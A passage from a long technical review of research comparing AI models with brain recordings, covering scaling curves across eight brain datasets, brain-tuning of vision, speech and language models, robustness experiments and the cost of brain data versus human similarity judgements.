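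Controlled access reduces these risks but makes it harder for outsiders to check published alignment scores. One compromise would be to release the shared part of a model and the average responses openly, and require an application for individual recordings and person-specific layers. Researchers could then test most AI models without handling any one person's brain data, although studies of how people differ would still need the individual recordings.

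## A comparison of 600 vision models across eight brain datasets

Researchers can use new brain recordings either to fit a better mapping from an AI model to the brain or to train the model itself. They can also train larger models on more pictures, without brain data, hoping that the models become more brain-like anyway. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compares how much each approach raises the alignment scores of vision models. Better mappings raised the scores most, but they don't make the models themselves more brain-like.

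### Eight datasets and one procedure

Most of the models came from an earlier project, in which Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks from scratch to label photographs (*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, 2024). The networks had between 150,000 and 304 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from 565 to 1.4 million pictures. For the new study, the team added 12 widely used models, some trained on 2.2 billion pictures, to check whether the trends continued at larger scales.

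| Dataset | Recording | Subjects | Pictures for fitting the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreemanZiemba2013 | Electrodes in V1 and V2 | Several macaques, pooled | 121 |
| MajajHong2015 | Electrodes in V4 and IT | 2 macaques | 2,880 |
| TVSD | Electrodes in V1, V4 and IT | 2 macaques | 22,248 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) | 7-tesla fMRI | 8 people | About 9,000 each |
| THINGS-fMRI | fMRI | 3 people | 8,640 |
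| THINGS-MEG | MEG | 4 people | 22,248 |
| THINGS-EEG1 | EEG | 10 people | 22,248 |
| THINGS-EEG2 | EEG | 10 people | 16,540 |

Throughout, Gokce and colleagues fitted a linear mapping to each brain region from the model layer that best predicted the region's activity. They scored the mapping on images they had not used to choose the layer, then divided the score by the noise ceiling. All the stimuli were still images, so the results don't cover motion.

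### The saturating curve

To describe how scores rise with each resource, they fitted the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is the alignment score and X is the amount of the resource, such as training pictures, parameters or computation. They used the same kind of curve for the number of pictures that go into fitting the mapping. For a linear mapping on TVSD, with X as the number of pictures divided by ten, Gokce and colleagues found E = 0.92, A = 0.81 and α = 0.25, with no need for the 10^λ term.

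- **E** is the score that the curve approaches as X grows, here 0.92.
- **A** sets how far below that limit the curve starts. With ten pictures, X is 1 and the predicted score is 0.92 − 0.81, or 0.11.
- **α** sets how quickly the gap closes. At 0.25, using ten times as many pictures shrinks the gap to 56% of its previous size.
- **10^λ** keeps the curve flat at first. If it equals 100, raising X from 1 to 10 only changes the sum in brackets from 101 to 110, but raising X from 1,000 to 10,000 changes it from 1,100 to 10,100.

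Gokce and Schrimpf had introduced the last term because some designs, including vision transformers, barely improved until they had trained on enough pictures.

With these values, the curve gives 0.71 for 2,225 pictures and 0.80 for the full 22,248. Ten times as many pictures would raise it to only 0.85. Gokce and colleagues call the mapping gains log-linear, which fairly describes the range they tested, but on TVSD each doubling of the number of pictures adds a little less than the one before.

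### Larger models, similar scores

More training pictures, parameters and computation each raised scores at first, but the gains levelled off on all eight datasets. The 12 added models followed the same curves, although most had trained on far more pictures than any model used to fit the curves.

Gokce and Schrimpf published a fitted curve for computation. With C as the number of arithmetic operations in training, the average score on their macaque recordings was

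S = 0.48 − 0.55(C / 10^13)^(−0.16)

This gives 0.35 for 10^17 operations, 0.42 for 10^19 and 0.45 for 10^21. They also found that adding pictures helped more than adding parameters. They estimate that ten times more computation is best spent on about five times as many pictures and a network only twice as large. The type of picture also mattered, as training on handwritten digits hardly improved alignment, and training on scenes improved it less than training on a broad range of objects.

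Gokce and colleagues' comparison of nine models shows the plateau clearly. AlexNet, from 2012, averaged 0.501 across the eight datasets. Qwen3-VL, a far more recent model that handles both pictures and text, came first with 0.542. Some individual datasets showed larger differences. On THINGS-fMRI, which includes many high-level visual areas, Qwen3-VL scored 0.497 and AlexNet 0.400. On FreemanZiemba2013, which measures responses to textures in two early areas, AlexNet scored highest. Progress in AI seems to have improved the match with later visual areas but done little for the earliest ones.

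Gokce and Schrimpf also measured whether networks confuse the same objects as primates do. Unlike the brain scores, this behavioural match showed no plateau below a perfect score. It improves extremely slowly, however, and the fitted curve, 1 − 1.4(C / 10^13)^(−0.06), doesn't reach 0.9 until C is about 10^32 operations, far beyond any training run so far. Brain scores and behaviour therefore shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, since behaviour can keep improving after brain scores have stalled.

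### Small gains from training on brain data

Brain-tuning means training an AI model further so that its internal activity better predicts brain recordings. Gokce and colleagues first fitted a linear mapping for each subject and brain region, and froze it so that any later improvement had to come from the network. They then adjusted the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the recordings. They alternated this with ordinary training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to limit how much the network forgot.

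Brain-tuning raised a small vision transformer's average score from 0.529 to 0.535, about a seventh of the difference between AlexNet's and Qwen3-VL's scores. It also slightly lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet. A bigger transformer gained the most, going from 0.539 to 0.547.

The gains were small, but they extended to other datasets. Scores rose by an average of 0.011 on held-out pictures from the dataset used for training, 0.006 on other datasets made with the same type of recording, and 0.005 on datasets made with a different type. Noise specific to one scanner or one group of volunteers wouldn't produce this pattern. When the team shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, alignment fell, including on datasets not used for training.

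Results also depended on the details:

- Recordings from later visual areas helped more than recordings from early ones.
- Two convolutional networks, an older type of design than transformers, gained little or even got worse.
- Training on THINGS-EEG1, the noisiest dataset, slightly lowered the average score.
- Heavier training backfired. With five times as many passes through the data and a learning rate 50 times higher, scores on the training dataset's own held-out pictures fell by 0.16.

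Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, raised a large convolutional network's average score from 0.523 to 0.539 without any brain data. That is more than twice the small transformer's gain from brain-tuning, although the networks were different and adversarial training slightly lowered the score on THINGS-fMRI. Anyone who claims a benefit from brain recordings should therefore check whether another kind of training would do as well without them.

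The best argument for brain-tuning is that more recordings led to higher scores, with no clear plateau, for every dataset except THINGS-EEG1. The plateau in ordinary training therefore isn't a fixed limit of these networks. But the gains were small, so they give little idea of how far the trend would continue.

### More recordings make a better mapping

Fitting the mapping to more pictures and responses produced the largest gains. The table shows scores with all the available data, along with the limit of the fitted curve for a linear mapping. Gokce and colleagues left out the two smallest datasets.

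| Dataset | Linear mapping | Limit of the linear curve | Shared attention mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVSD | 0.801 | 0.92 | 0.846 |
| NSD | 0.693 | 0.78 | 0.724 |
| THINGS-fMRI | 0.458 | 1.00 | 0.487 |
| THINGS-MEG | 0.453 | 1.00 | 0.414 |
| THINGS-EEG2 | 0.447 | 1.00 | 0.434 |
| THINGS-EEG1 | 0.245 | 1.00 | 0.257 |
| Average | 0.516 | | 0.527 |

The curves are so far from levelling off that the data can't determine where they end. The limits of 1.00 are therefore not reliable evidence that enough data would make the predictions perfect.

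On THINGS-fMRI, the curve doesn't even reach 0.6 until each person has seen roughly 200,000 pictures. The volunteers saw 8,640 each over 12 sessions, so at that pace, seeing 200,000 would take each person around 300 sessions.

Cleaner recordings are a more practical route. NSD used about as many pictures per person as THINGS-fMRI, but it used a 7-tesla scanner and showed most pictures three times instead of once. Its score was 0.693, compared with 0.458 for THINGS-fMRI. The two datasets also cover different brain regions, so data quality may not account for the whole difference.

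The claim that mapping data helps most also depends on where each curve starts. A mapping fitted to a few hundred pictures is bound to be poor, so it has a lot of room to improve. The comparison also leaves out cost, and an hour of recording from a monkey costs far more than downloading another thousand photographs.

### Sharing a mapping between people

A linear mapping needs an enormous number of weights. Suppose a vision transformer divides each picture into 196 patches and computes 384 features for each patch, which makes 75,264 numbers per picture. The mapping needs a weight for each of these numbers at every voxel, so mapping to a region with 3,000 voxels would take about 226 million weights.

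Gokce and colleagues' attention mapping first condenses the picture into 16 summaries, each a weighted average of patch features, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. One summary might draw mainly on patches that contain a face, wherever the face appears. With 384 numbers per summary, each voxel needs only 6,144 weights, and the region needs about 18 million. Producing the summaries adds comparatively few. In the actual study, the linear mapping averaged 230 million parameters, and the shared attention mapping averaged 21 million.

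In the shared version, everyone in a dataset uses the same summaries, but each person has their own final weights. TRIBE v2 and digital twins of mouse visual cortex combine shared and individual parts in much the same way. Sharing accounts for little of the saving in parameters, since a separate attention mapping for each person needs only 25 million. But it does account for the better scores, since separate attention mappings averaged 0.503, below the linear mapping's 0.516, while the shared version averaged 0.527.

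Having fewer parameters isn't enough by itself. Two other compact mappings, which first averaged the features over all patches, scored between 0.428 and 0.455. They may have done worse because averaging discards the positions of objects, as it does in TRIBE v2. The linear mapping still did better than the shared one on THINGS-MEG and THINGS-EEG2.

### A better mapping or a better model

Fitting the mapping to ten times as many pictures raises the score on TVSD by about 0.09, roughly fifteen times the 0.006 that brain-tuning added to the small transformer's average. However, only the gain from brain-tuning reflects a more brain-like representation, because fitting the mapping to more pictures doesn't change the network.

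The fitted limits show roughly how much of the remaining error is due to limited mapping data. A score of 0.80 on TVSD means the predictions account for 64% of the explainable variance, while the limit of 0.92 corresponds to 85%. More mapping data could therefore supply about 21 of the missing 36 percentage points. The other 15 would require a different network or a more flexible mapping. On NSD, which has the best human scans in the comparison, the same calculation gives 13 points for more mapping data and 39 for everything else, so most of the shortfall would remain however many pictures the volunteers saw.

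These figures rely on extrapolated curves, and the division of processing between the mapping and the network is not entirely clear. The attention mapping selects parts of the picture, whereas a linear mapping leaves that selection to the network. A sufficiently flexible mapping could do much of the network's processing itself.

Dividing by the noise ceiling corrects for noise in the test recordings, but not for a mapping fitted to too little data. The higher score on TVSD (0.801) than on THINGS-fMRI (0.458) therefore doesn't show that networks resemble monkey brains more than human brains. Comparisons between models are safer when every model is tested on the same recordings with the same kind of mapping.

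Better mappings are still useful for alignment because they make it easier to tell which of two models is more brain-like and give brain-tuning a more accurate target. They could also help the factory operator look for a pattern for injury without changing the model.

### Are better models more brain-like?

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 models with brain scans from NSD. It used centered kernel alignment, which, like RSA, does not fit a mapping between model and brain. Better-performing models tended to be more brain-like, with a correlation between performance and alignment of 0.89 for the 36 language models and 0.53 for the 594 vision models.

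This correlation is consistent with the plateau, because a correlation measures how consistently two things rise together, not how much they rise. If every ten-point gain in accuracy raised alignment by exactly 0.001, the correlation would be perfect even though the gains were negligible. Shen and colleagues also found diminishing returns. Gokce and colleagues likewise found that more accurate networks had higher alignment scores in every brain region they tested, with smaller gains among the most accurate.

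The difference between 0.89 and 0.53 is harder to interpret. The volunteers in NSD looked at photographs, while the language models processed captions describing them. The 2026 version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* says that the language result therefore reflects the meaning of the scenes and is not directly comparable with the vision result. The comparison also included only 36 language models, many from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 36 unrelated models would.

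Shen and colleagues also followed models through training and found that alignment rose before performance did. They suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards greater ability. The 2026 version adds a statistical test, in which past alignment predicted later performance better than past performance predicted later alignment. It more cautiously calls alignment an early correlate of learning, which fits the evidence better because alignment could rise first without causing the gain in performance.

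*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* challenges the idea that performance drives alignment. Its networks all trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but with different numbers of classes. The researchers made eight broad classes by splitting the photographs at the middle of each of the three main axes along which an existing network's representations varied. Each of these labels carries three bits of information, compared with about ten for the usual 1,000 categories.

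Networks trained on as few as eight categories aligned with high-level visual areas in both people and macaques at least as well as the network trained on 1,000. They also matched human similarity judgments better than every other model tested, including much larger ones. The judgments came from about 12,000 people, who picked the odd one out of three objects 4.7 million times in total.

Because an existing network supplied the classes, some of its knowledge may have leaked into the labels. But classes based on handmade distinctions or on a standard hierarchy of word meanings gave similar results. The type of distinction still mattered. When the researchers based the classes on raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, the networks scored below an untrained one.

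The coarse-label result shows that, at least by these scores, a network doesn't have to master fine categories to become brain-like. It is still compatible with the value of more training pictures, because these networks were all trained on the same large collection. It may also explain why alignment rises early in training. If networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and the broad ones are enough for a high score, alignment will rise before performance on difficult benchmarks does.

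Two studies' results on behaviour still seem to conflict. Gokce and Schrimpf found that scale kept helping, while in the other study small networks trained with coarse labels beat much larger models. But Gokce and Schrimpf measured which objects a network confuses, and the other study measured which objects people consider similar. Broad categories are enough for many odd-one-out choices, such as telling a car from a dog and a wolf. The factory operator needs finer distinctions, such as between a worker lying injured and one asleep, and a network could score well on the odd-one-out test without making them.

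## Training AI models on brain recordings

A network will learn to tell an injured worker from a sleeping one only if its training rewards the distinction. Someone could label thousands of photographs to teach it, but nobody can foresee every distinction that will matter. Brain recordings might supply some of the unlabeled ones, because people's brains respond differently to the two scenes even when people are not asked to compare them.

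In the 600-model comparison, brain-tuning barely raised the alignment scores of vision models. Researchers have had more success using brain recordings to make vision models harder to fool and speech models better at language. They have also tried using the recordings to improve models' moral judgement, so far without success.

### Adding a brain signal to the loss

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. To train on brain data as well, researchers add a second term:

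L = L_task + λ L_brain

Here λ sets how much weight the brain data have in training. When λ is zero, the network is trained in the ordinary way. If λ is too large, the network may get worse at its task.

One common choice for L_brain is a prediction error. Researchers attach a linear layer, called a head, that turns the network's activity into predicted brain responses, and penalize the difference between the predictions and the recordings. The head and the network usually train together, so the head may account for some of the improvement. To check whether the network itself has become more brain-like, researchers discard the head, fit a new mapping, and test it on held-out recordings.

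The other choice is an RSA loss, which needs no head. It compares the dissimilarity matrices of the brain and the network for a batch of pictures. In the earlier example, the brain's dissimilarities were 0.2 for the dog and the wolf, 0.9 for the dog and the car, and 0.8 for the wolf and the car. The network's were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so the squared differences are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04. Most of the loss comes from the dog and the car, so training mainly pushes the network's patterns for those two further apart, but the loss doesn't specify which units change.

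### What labels leave out

Ninety of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Ordinary training penalizes a network as heavily for mistaking one breed of terrier for another as for mistaking a terrier for a truck. A person's visual cortex presumably responds much more similarly to two terriers than to a terrier and a truck, and an RSA loss would train the network to reflect that difference.

Mineault and colleagues see brain-tuning as a form of process supervision, which means training a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. For example, two drivers might brake at the same moment, one because a child has stepped into the road and the other because the car in front has braked. Behavioural data would label both actions "brake". A network that learned only to follow brake lights would perform well until a child stepped into an otherwise empty road. Brain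 recordings from the two drivers might show that they braked for different reasons.

Mineault and colleagues expect brain data to be most useful where people can't easily provide labels, as with complex emotions, or can't explain how they do something, as with intuitions about other people. They also list hidden states such as intent and malice, where it matters whether someone's thoughts match their behaviour. These are proposals, and most experiments so far have dealt with simpler things.

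### Early results in vision

Mineault and colleagues collected four experiments that used recordings from animals to make image classifiers more robust:

| Recordings | How researchers used them | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1, 5,100 pictures | Loss for matching similarities | Noisy pictures | 13% to 23% |
| 188 neurons in macaque IT, 2,880 pictures | Loss based on centered kernel alignment | Adversarial pictures | 10% to 21% |
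| 102 neurons in macaque V1, 450 textures and noise patterns | A first stage built to work like V1 | Adversarial pictures | 18% to 37% |
| 458 neurons in macaque V1, 24,075 pictures | Network also had to predict the responses | Distorted pictures | 9% |

The adversarial pictures contained changes like those that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. The largest gains came from building known properties of V1 into the network, which is closer to copying a design than to training on recordings.

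Most of the experiments behind these gains compared the brain-trained network with one that had no defence. An undefended network makes so many errors under a strong attack that many changes would help, so the gains may be less impressive than they look for so few neurons. A safety engineer would want to know whether brain data improve on adversarial training, the standard defence.

It is also unclear why the method works. The animals saw only ordinary pictures, so the recordings contained no examples of how a brain handles an attack. The method may work because matching the brain makes networks rely more on broad shapes and less on fine detail, which is easier to tamper with.

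### A network in place of the brain

Mineault and colleagues investigated this in simulations, using a small, robust network (the "teacher") in place of the brain. They made the teacher robust by adversarially training it on many short one-dimensional signals, which a program can generate in any quantity. They then trained student networks in several ways and tested them with adversarial attacks.

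With the smallest training set, and an attacker who could change each value in a signal by up to 0.16, the students scored as follows:

| Student's training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels, plus an RSA loss for matching the teacher's three hidden layers | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

The student that matched the teacher's representations got about three-quarters of the benefit of adversarial training without being trained on any attacks. So matching representations can transfer robustness, at least between networks. But adversarial training worked better and needed no teacher. Combining the two added at most one percentage point, and Mineault and colleagues estimate that doubling the computation used for adversarial training could achieve the same gain.

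The setup was also easier than training on brain recordings would be. The teacher was robust to exactly the kind of attack that the students faced, and the students could copy the activity of whole layers. A brain differs from an artificial network far more than the teacher differed from the students, and experimenters can record only a sample of its neurons.

### Why noise decides whether it works

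Mineault and colleagues repeated the experiment with small colour photographs and added noise to the teacher's activity. As the noise increased, the benefit shrank and then disappeared. Real recordings are always noisy, so this may be the most important result for anyone planning to train AI models on them.

A rough calculation shows that noise in brain recordings can reverse which concepts appear more similar. Suppose a brain's pattern for a dog correlates at 0.8 with its pattern for a wolf and 0.7 with that for a fox. If noise and signal have equal variance, noise halves both correlations on average, to 0.40 and 0.35. With 100 independent neurons, each estimate also has a random error of about 0.09, which is larger than the difference of 0.05. A network trained to match these estimates would often learn that dogs are more similar to foxes than to wolves.

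Showing each picture four times would widen the difference to 0.08 and reduce the error to about 0.06, so the difference would still be only slightly larger than the error. Recording 10,000 neurons instead of 100 would cut the error to about 0.009 and make the correct order clear. High-density probes and large-field microscopes therefore matter for training as well as for measurement, especially since the distinctions most worth copying are probably fine ones, which are the first to be lost in noise.

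A digital twin offers another way to remove noise, because it gives the same prediction every time it is shown a given picture. It can also make predictions for millions of pictures the animal never saw. Mineault and colleagues suggest training AI models on a twin's predictions instead of the raw recordings, and cite the mouse V1 experiment as a precedent.

However, the twin replaces random errors, which partly average out over many pictures, with systematic ones. A distinction the twin fails to capture will be missing every time. The twin is also an artificial network, so an attack might fool it but not the animal. Mineault and colleagues therefore want researchers to record how brains respond to adversarial pictures and use those recordings to build robust twins. Their simulations give little reason to expect brain data to beat existing defences without cleaner recordings or better twins.

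### Speech models that listened to podcasts

Speech models represent sound better than meaning, a weakness that brain data might help with. For example, they represent "divine" as closer to "divide" than to "god". In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried to correct this using fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of podcast stories.

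The models came from three families, Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, in versions with about 90 million parameters. A linear head predicted the activity of 30,000 to 50,000 reliable voxels, and training adjusted the model to reduce the squared error of these predictions. A separate copy was trained for each listener and tested on a story left out of training.

In Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, alignment with the brain's later language regions rose by about 30%. Whisper showed no significant gain there, and no model improved in the primary auditory cortex. In all three families, the match with language regions came to depend less on simple properties of the sound. Moussa and colleagues checked this by removing from each model's activity everything those properties could predict, then measuring the remaining alignment.

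Brain-tuning also improved performance on five of six language tasks, including recognizing speech and matching a spoken request to one of 46 actions. Emotion recognition, which depends heavily on tone of voice, hardly changed. To check that the recordings were responsible, Moussa and colleagues trained other copies on different targets:

- **Shuffled recordings**, which no longer matched the audio, made both alignment and task performance worse.
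- **More of the same audio**, without any brain data, left task performance about the same.
- **The activity of a larger speech model** lowered alignment and generally helped less than brain-tuning on the tasks.
- **The activity of Llama 2**, a language model trained on text, worked slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most.

The first three results are good evidence that the recordings contained useful information. The last one weakens the case for using brain data to improve AI, because running Llama 2 on a transcript is far cheaper than scanning eight people's brains. The two tasks were identifying the phonemes in a clip and sorting sentences into types designed to test pronunciation. These seem to depend more on sound than meaning, so matching requests to actions is a more convincing test of understanding.

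The gains from brain-tuning also shrank as the models got bigger. A brain-tuned HuBERT with 90 million parameters came close to an ordinary one with 320 million, which is useful if computing power is scarce. But the best AI models are far larger than either, and six hours of recordings may add little to what they have already learned. The gains did increase with more recordings, so larger datasets might compensate.

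### From one listener to many

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained a single model on about 16 hours of brain recordings from each of three listeners. They projected the recordings onto a common brain surface and used one shared prediction head. For each clip, the model learned to predict the three listeners' responses in turn. This worked better than predicting their average, possibly because averaging discards real information along with the noise.

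The researchers then fitted mappings for people who had not taken part in the training. The brain-tuned model needed about a fifth of the usual data to match the original model's best alignment score, while models tuned on only one listener needed about two-fifths. With all the data, alignment rose by up to 50%.

Additional training data helped more when the recordings came from several listeners. With less than six hours of stories, training on three people was no better for new listeners than training on one. With more than six hours, the one-person models stopped improving on new listeners, while the three-person model kept improving. A plausible reason is that a model trained on one person's recordings eventually starts learning that person's quirks, which is another reason to record more people. On language tasks, however, the three-person model only matched a model trained on Llama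 2's activity.

The next step was a model designed mainly to predict brain responses. Moussa and Toneva (2026) trained this model, RABBiT, on recordings of the six Courtois volunteers watching *Friends*, then tested it on the average responses of 324 other people listening to stories. It predicted responses in auditory and temporal language regions better than TRIBE v2, although it is about 80 times smaller. When they froze its speech model, so that the recordings could no longer change it, accuracy dropped to about 60% of its previous level. Replacing the speech model with one more than three times as large made almost no difference.

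RABBiT's results therefore show that brain-tuning can matter more than model size for predicting brain activity, but not that it makes a model better at anything else. Adding the podcast recordings to RABBiT's training did not consistently help, which suggests that datasets from different laboratories are still hard to combine. Much of this research aims to explain the brain and only secondarily to improve AI. Toneva (2026) argues in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* for treating AI models the way biologists treat laboratory animals, as stand-ins that scientists can alter and study.

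### Making a language model less brain-like

Text models have been brain-tuned for longer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) traces the approach to 2019, when researchers trained BERT to predict brain activity. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead trained models to predict brain activity badly.

They used BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, along with fMRI from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or a set of podcast stories. The loss was

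L = 0.1 L_language + 10 L_brain

where L_language measures how well the model predicts words and L_brain falls as its predictions of brain activity improve. (The weights are so different because the two losses have different scales.) While the head learned to predict the recordings, a device called a gradient reversal layer changed the rest of the model in whatever way made the head's job harder. Information that predicted brain activity gradually disappeared from the model's representations. A control model went through the same procedure with the brain scans in shuffled order.

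The misaligned and control models remained about equally good at predicting words, but the misaligned models did worse across more than 200 tests of linguistic knowledge, especially on meaning and grammar. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of recordings, and the results with the other set were inconsistent. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity more accurately, and these did better than the original models on tests of meaning and grammar.

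Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Activity in language regions varies with the grammar and meaning of what a person reads, so deleting everything that predicts this activity also deletes information about grammar and meaning. Shuffled scans have no real connection to the text, so the control model lost much less of this information. A fairer control would delete a similar amount of linguistic information chosen without reference to the brain. The brain-tuned models are better evidence that recordings can add something useful.

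### Steering a model along brain-derived directions

Researchers can also use brain data with little training, by adding a fixed vector to a layer's activity while the model runs. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* looked for directions common to language models' activity and fMRI from people solving reasoning problems, then shifted the models' activity along those directions and also used them in fine-tuning. Across ten models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. These gains added to those from training on text, and some carried over to other types of reasoning.

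These models are roughly 17 to 800 times as large as the 90-million-parameter speech models, so the result is a good reason not to rule out brain data for large models. But 13 points is the best case. The models also predicted brain activity less well within a single type of reasoning than across all types together. Part of the overall match may therefore reflect the kind of problem a person was solving rather than the steps they took. A model could benefit from being nudged towards the right kind of reasoning without learning to carry it out as people do.

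*Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) used MEG recordings to find directions for steering language models without fine-tuning. The strongest effect was on how common the model's words were. Steering along the brain-derived direction changed this as intended, while a comparable direction found from text alone had the opposite effect and made the output less fluent. Results from a check against fMRI were inconsistent across people. Word frequency is also very different from a concept such as injury, and counting words in a large body of text measures it well without brain recordings.

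### The attempt at moral judgement

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI data from a 2013 study of how people judge accidental and intentional wrongs. Participants read about both kinds and rated how bad each action was. Most people judge a worker who knocks over a colleague's ladder on purpose much more harshly than one who does it by accident, even if the injury is the same.

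They trained four language models to predict this brain activity, to answer questions from ETHICS, a set of everyday moral dilemmas, or to do both. The accuracy figures are averages over several training runs, and the alignment scores are correlations between predicted and recorded activity.

| Model | Accuracy, trained on ETHICS only | Accuracy, trained on ETHICS and fMRI | Alignment before any fine-tuning | Alignment after training on both |
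|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | – | – |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Brain data didn't reliably improve accuracy and didn't raise alignment. Scores were no better in regions linked to moral reasoning than in visual regions, which served as a control. The differences in accuracy mean little because results varied widely between runs. DeBERTa, for example, had only three runs with ETHICS alone, and their estimated range was about 50% to 90%.

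Alignment never rose, so the experiment can't show whether a model with more human-like representations of moral situations would judge them better. *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, the team's post about the project, calls the attempt inconclusive. Karpov et al. and Mineault et al. both suspect that the dataset was too small. The speech models were trained on hours of recordings from each listener, and moral judgement is probably harder to read from a scan than a spoken story is. A fair test would require many hours of recordings of people making moral judgements.

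### Bits per second, and per dollar

Whether such recordings are worth paying for depends partly on whether they would provide more information than questioning people. Information rate offers a rough way to compare the two. A correct choice among 32 equally likely options provides 5 bits. If a decoder reading someone's choices from their brain gets one in ten wrong, it provides about 4 bits per choice.

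Mineault and colleagues compiled published rates in 2024:

| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech, in many languages | 39 |
| Typical limit for a wide range of other behaviour | 10 |
| EEG, when people choose between flickering targets | 16.9 |
| Electrodes in the cortex, decoding attempted speech | 13.3 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 |
| OPM-MEG, when people spell | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movements | 0.09 |

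Electrodes in the cortex had passed the 10-bit mark, and fMRI was within a factor of two of it. The high figure for EEG is less relevant because it comes from a task in which each target on a screen flickers at its own rate, and the visual cortex follows the flicker of whichever one the person looks at. Functional ultrasound may have more potential than its score suggests, since the experiment imaged only a small volume of brain. Using a thin, flexible array on the brain's surface, researchers had also decoded, at 45 bits per second, what an animal saw.

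The figure for fMRI may overstate how much information comes from the scanner, because text decoders usually include a language model, which can guess much of a sentence from the words before it. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) connected fMRI recordings to Llama 3.2 and found that the model tended to rely on predicting text instead of using the noisy brain signal. The paper recommends a blind control, which measures how well the decoder does without real brain data. Only the improvement over that control counts as information from the brain.

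Information accurately decoded from a brain recording can still be useless for training. If a volunteer listens to a story and a decoder recovers the words, the researchers get a transcript they already had. Decoding rates don't measure the useful information, which is whatever the recording reveals beyond the stimulus and the person's answers, such as which detail made a driver brake.

Asking people questions also provides more information per dollar than fMRI, even when the questions are slow and simple. Choosing the odd one out of three pictures provides at most 1.6 bits. At four seconds per choice and $15 an hour, that is up to about 95 bits per dollar. An fMRI scanner running at 7 bits per second and $1,000 an hour provides about 25 bits per dollar. These prices are only illustrative.

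### Learning from similarity judgements

The odd-one-out task is the basis of the strongest rival to brain-tuning. Like an RSA loss, it trains a network on which things people treat as similar, but the information comes from their choices. In the usual version, the network assigns a similarity s to each pair of pictures. The chance that it leaves out the car, given a dog, a wolf and a car, is

P(car is the odd one out) = exp(s_dog,wolf) / (exp(s_dog,wolf) + exp(s_dog,car) + exp(s_wolf,car))

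If the dog and the wolf have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs have 0, the chance is 79%. Training adjusts the representations to make people's actual choices more likely.

Human choices are cheap but still too few to cover everything a large model sees. Muttenthaler, working with a different group of colleagues, published a way around this in 2025, which Mineault and colleagues describe from an earlier version:

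1. People choose the odd one out in many sets of three pictures.
2. Researchers use these choices to build a teacher model that makes similar ones.
3. The teacher judges a much larger number of ImageNet pictures.
4. Other vision models train on the teacher's judgements.

The resulting models' similarity judgments matched people's more closely. The models also learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Researchers hope to get the same benefits from brain data, but these models were trained without brain scans.

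Training on other kinds of behaviour can also make a network more brain-like, even without brain recordings. In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues cite, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognizing it, and a network learned to concentrate on the same parts. The network became harder to fool, relied less on fine detail and better matched neurons in macaque IT.

As with a digital twin, any mistake the teacher model makes will spread to every model that learns from it. Similarity judgements also tend to be coarse, and they depend on which three pictures appear together. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining human judgements, for the broad arrangement of concepts, with brain recordings from animals, for the fine detail of early vision.

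The cheapest first step for the factory operator would be to show people three scenes, two of injuries and one of a worker asleep, and ask which is the odd one out. Brain recordings would be worth their cost if a model could learn something from them that it couldn't learn from these answers. Researchers could test that by training one copy of a model on people's judgements and another on brain scans, spending the same amount on each dataset, then comparing the two copies on distinctions that neither dataset was designed to cover.

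## Tests of whether a high score means a real match

Comparing a model trained on people's judgements with one trained on brain scans is only useful if the score can distinguish between them. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a standard score can do this. They simulated data from a known model and found that this model often didn't get the highest score.

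They used the odd-one-out task with 1,854 photographs:

1. They took 20 vision models and fitted a linear mapping for each, so that its predictions matched 4.5 million human choices as closely as possible.
2. They made each model's choices as variable as people's. (One person's choice matched the majority's 67.8% of the time.)
3. They picked one fitted model as the source and generated up to 4.2 million artificial choices from it.
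4. They gave these choices to all 20 original models, including the source, and fitted a new mapping for each from scratch.
5. They checked which model best predicted choices about photographs left out of the fitting.

They ran this test 600 times for each dataset size, using each of the 20 models as the source 30 times. With a few thousand choices, the source ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Adding ten more candidates lowered the highest rate to about 70%.

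With the most data, the highest-scoring model had the same broad kind of training as the source in only 73.7% of simulations.

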